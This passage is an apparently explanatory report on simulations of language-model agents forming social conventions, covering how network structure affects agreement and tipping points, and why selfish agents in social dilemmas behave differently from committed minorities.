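The fully connected population was the hardest to change for GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ's weak conventions. Tests on well-mixed populations would therefore overstate how robust these groups are. But Llama's strong conventions were easiest to overturn in the fully connected population. The networks followed no consistent order for QwQ's strong conventions and did not differ significantly for Llama's weak ones.

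The order in the first four rows follows the number of ties per agent, from four to 9,999. The very unequal network also had about twice as many ties as the nearly equal one, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of hubs from the effect of having more neighbours.

Networks also affected how conventions first formed. With every model except Llama, agents took longer to agree when they had fewer ties, up to 12 times as long with four ties each as in a fully connected population. But fixed neighbours sometimes made agreement possible. Llama agents never settled on "young" or "old" in a fully connected population of 1,000 or more, yet they always did with four fixed neighbours each. They failed again when the researchers reshuffled the ties before every interaction. In two cases, both with GPT-4o, the network changed which word usually became the convention.

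Passaro and colleagues tested only two competing words at a time and only agents that remembered five interactions. In the earlier team's tests, the extracted rules closely reproduced the behaviour of live models. But all four models are now old, and their results differed so much that the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for newer models.

### Why selfish agents are a different problem

A selfish agent would not promote a new convention while most others use the old one, because doing so would lower its payoff. With Ashery and colleagues' payoffs, if 90 percent of partners use the old name, an agent gains an average of 85 points per interaction by using it and loses 35 by using the new one. A selfish agent would therefore help preserve the convention while most others follow it, and help complete the change once most have abandoned it. These results therefore do not show that a group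 can tolerate up to 16 percent selfish agents, or only 3 percent if they are hubs.

In a social dilemma, a selfish agent gains by ceasing to cooperate, and in the six-person game it gains the same amount however many others have already stopped. A small minority promoting a new convention faces pressure to give up until it reaches the critical fraction, but free-riders in a well-mixed population face no such pressure. There is therefore no number of free-riders below which payoffs push the group back towards cooperation.

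The stag hunt is the dilemma most like a convention, and it does have a critical fraction of fixed defectors. In the earlier example that fraction was 20 percent, although the other 80 percent of the population were also selfish.

The effect of hubs does not apply to selfish agents either. A committed hub spreads a new convention because it takes part in many interactions and never abandons the convention, whereas a selfish hub may stop defecting once its neighbours copy it.

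A group can keep cooperating despite having many selfish agents, depending on how the other members respond to them. About 60 percent of the players in Mao and colleagues' experiment were selfish, yet the cooperation rate never fell below 84 percent, because selfish players who defected early would have lost the cooperation of the rest.
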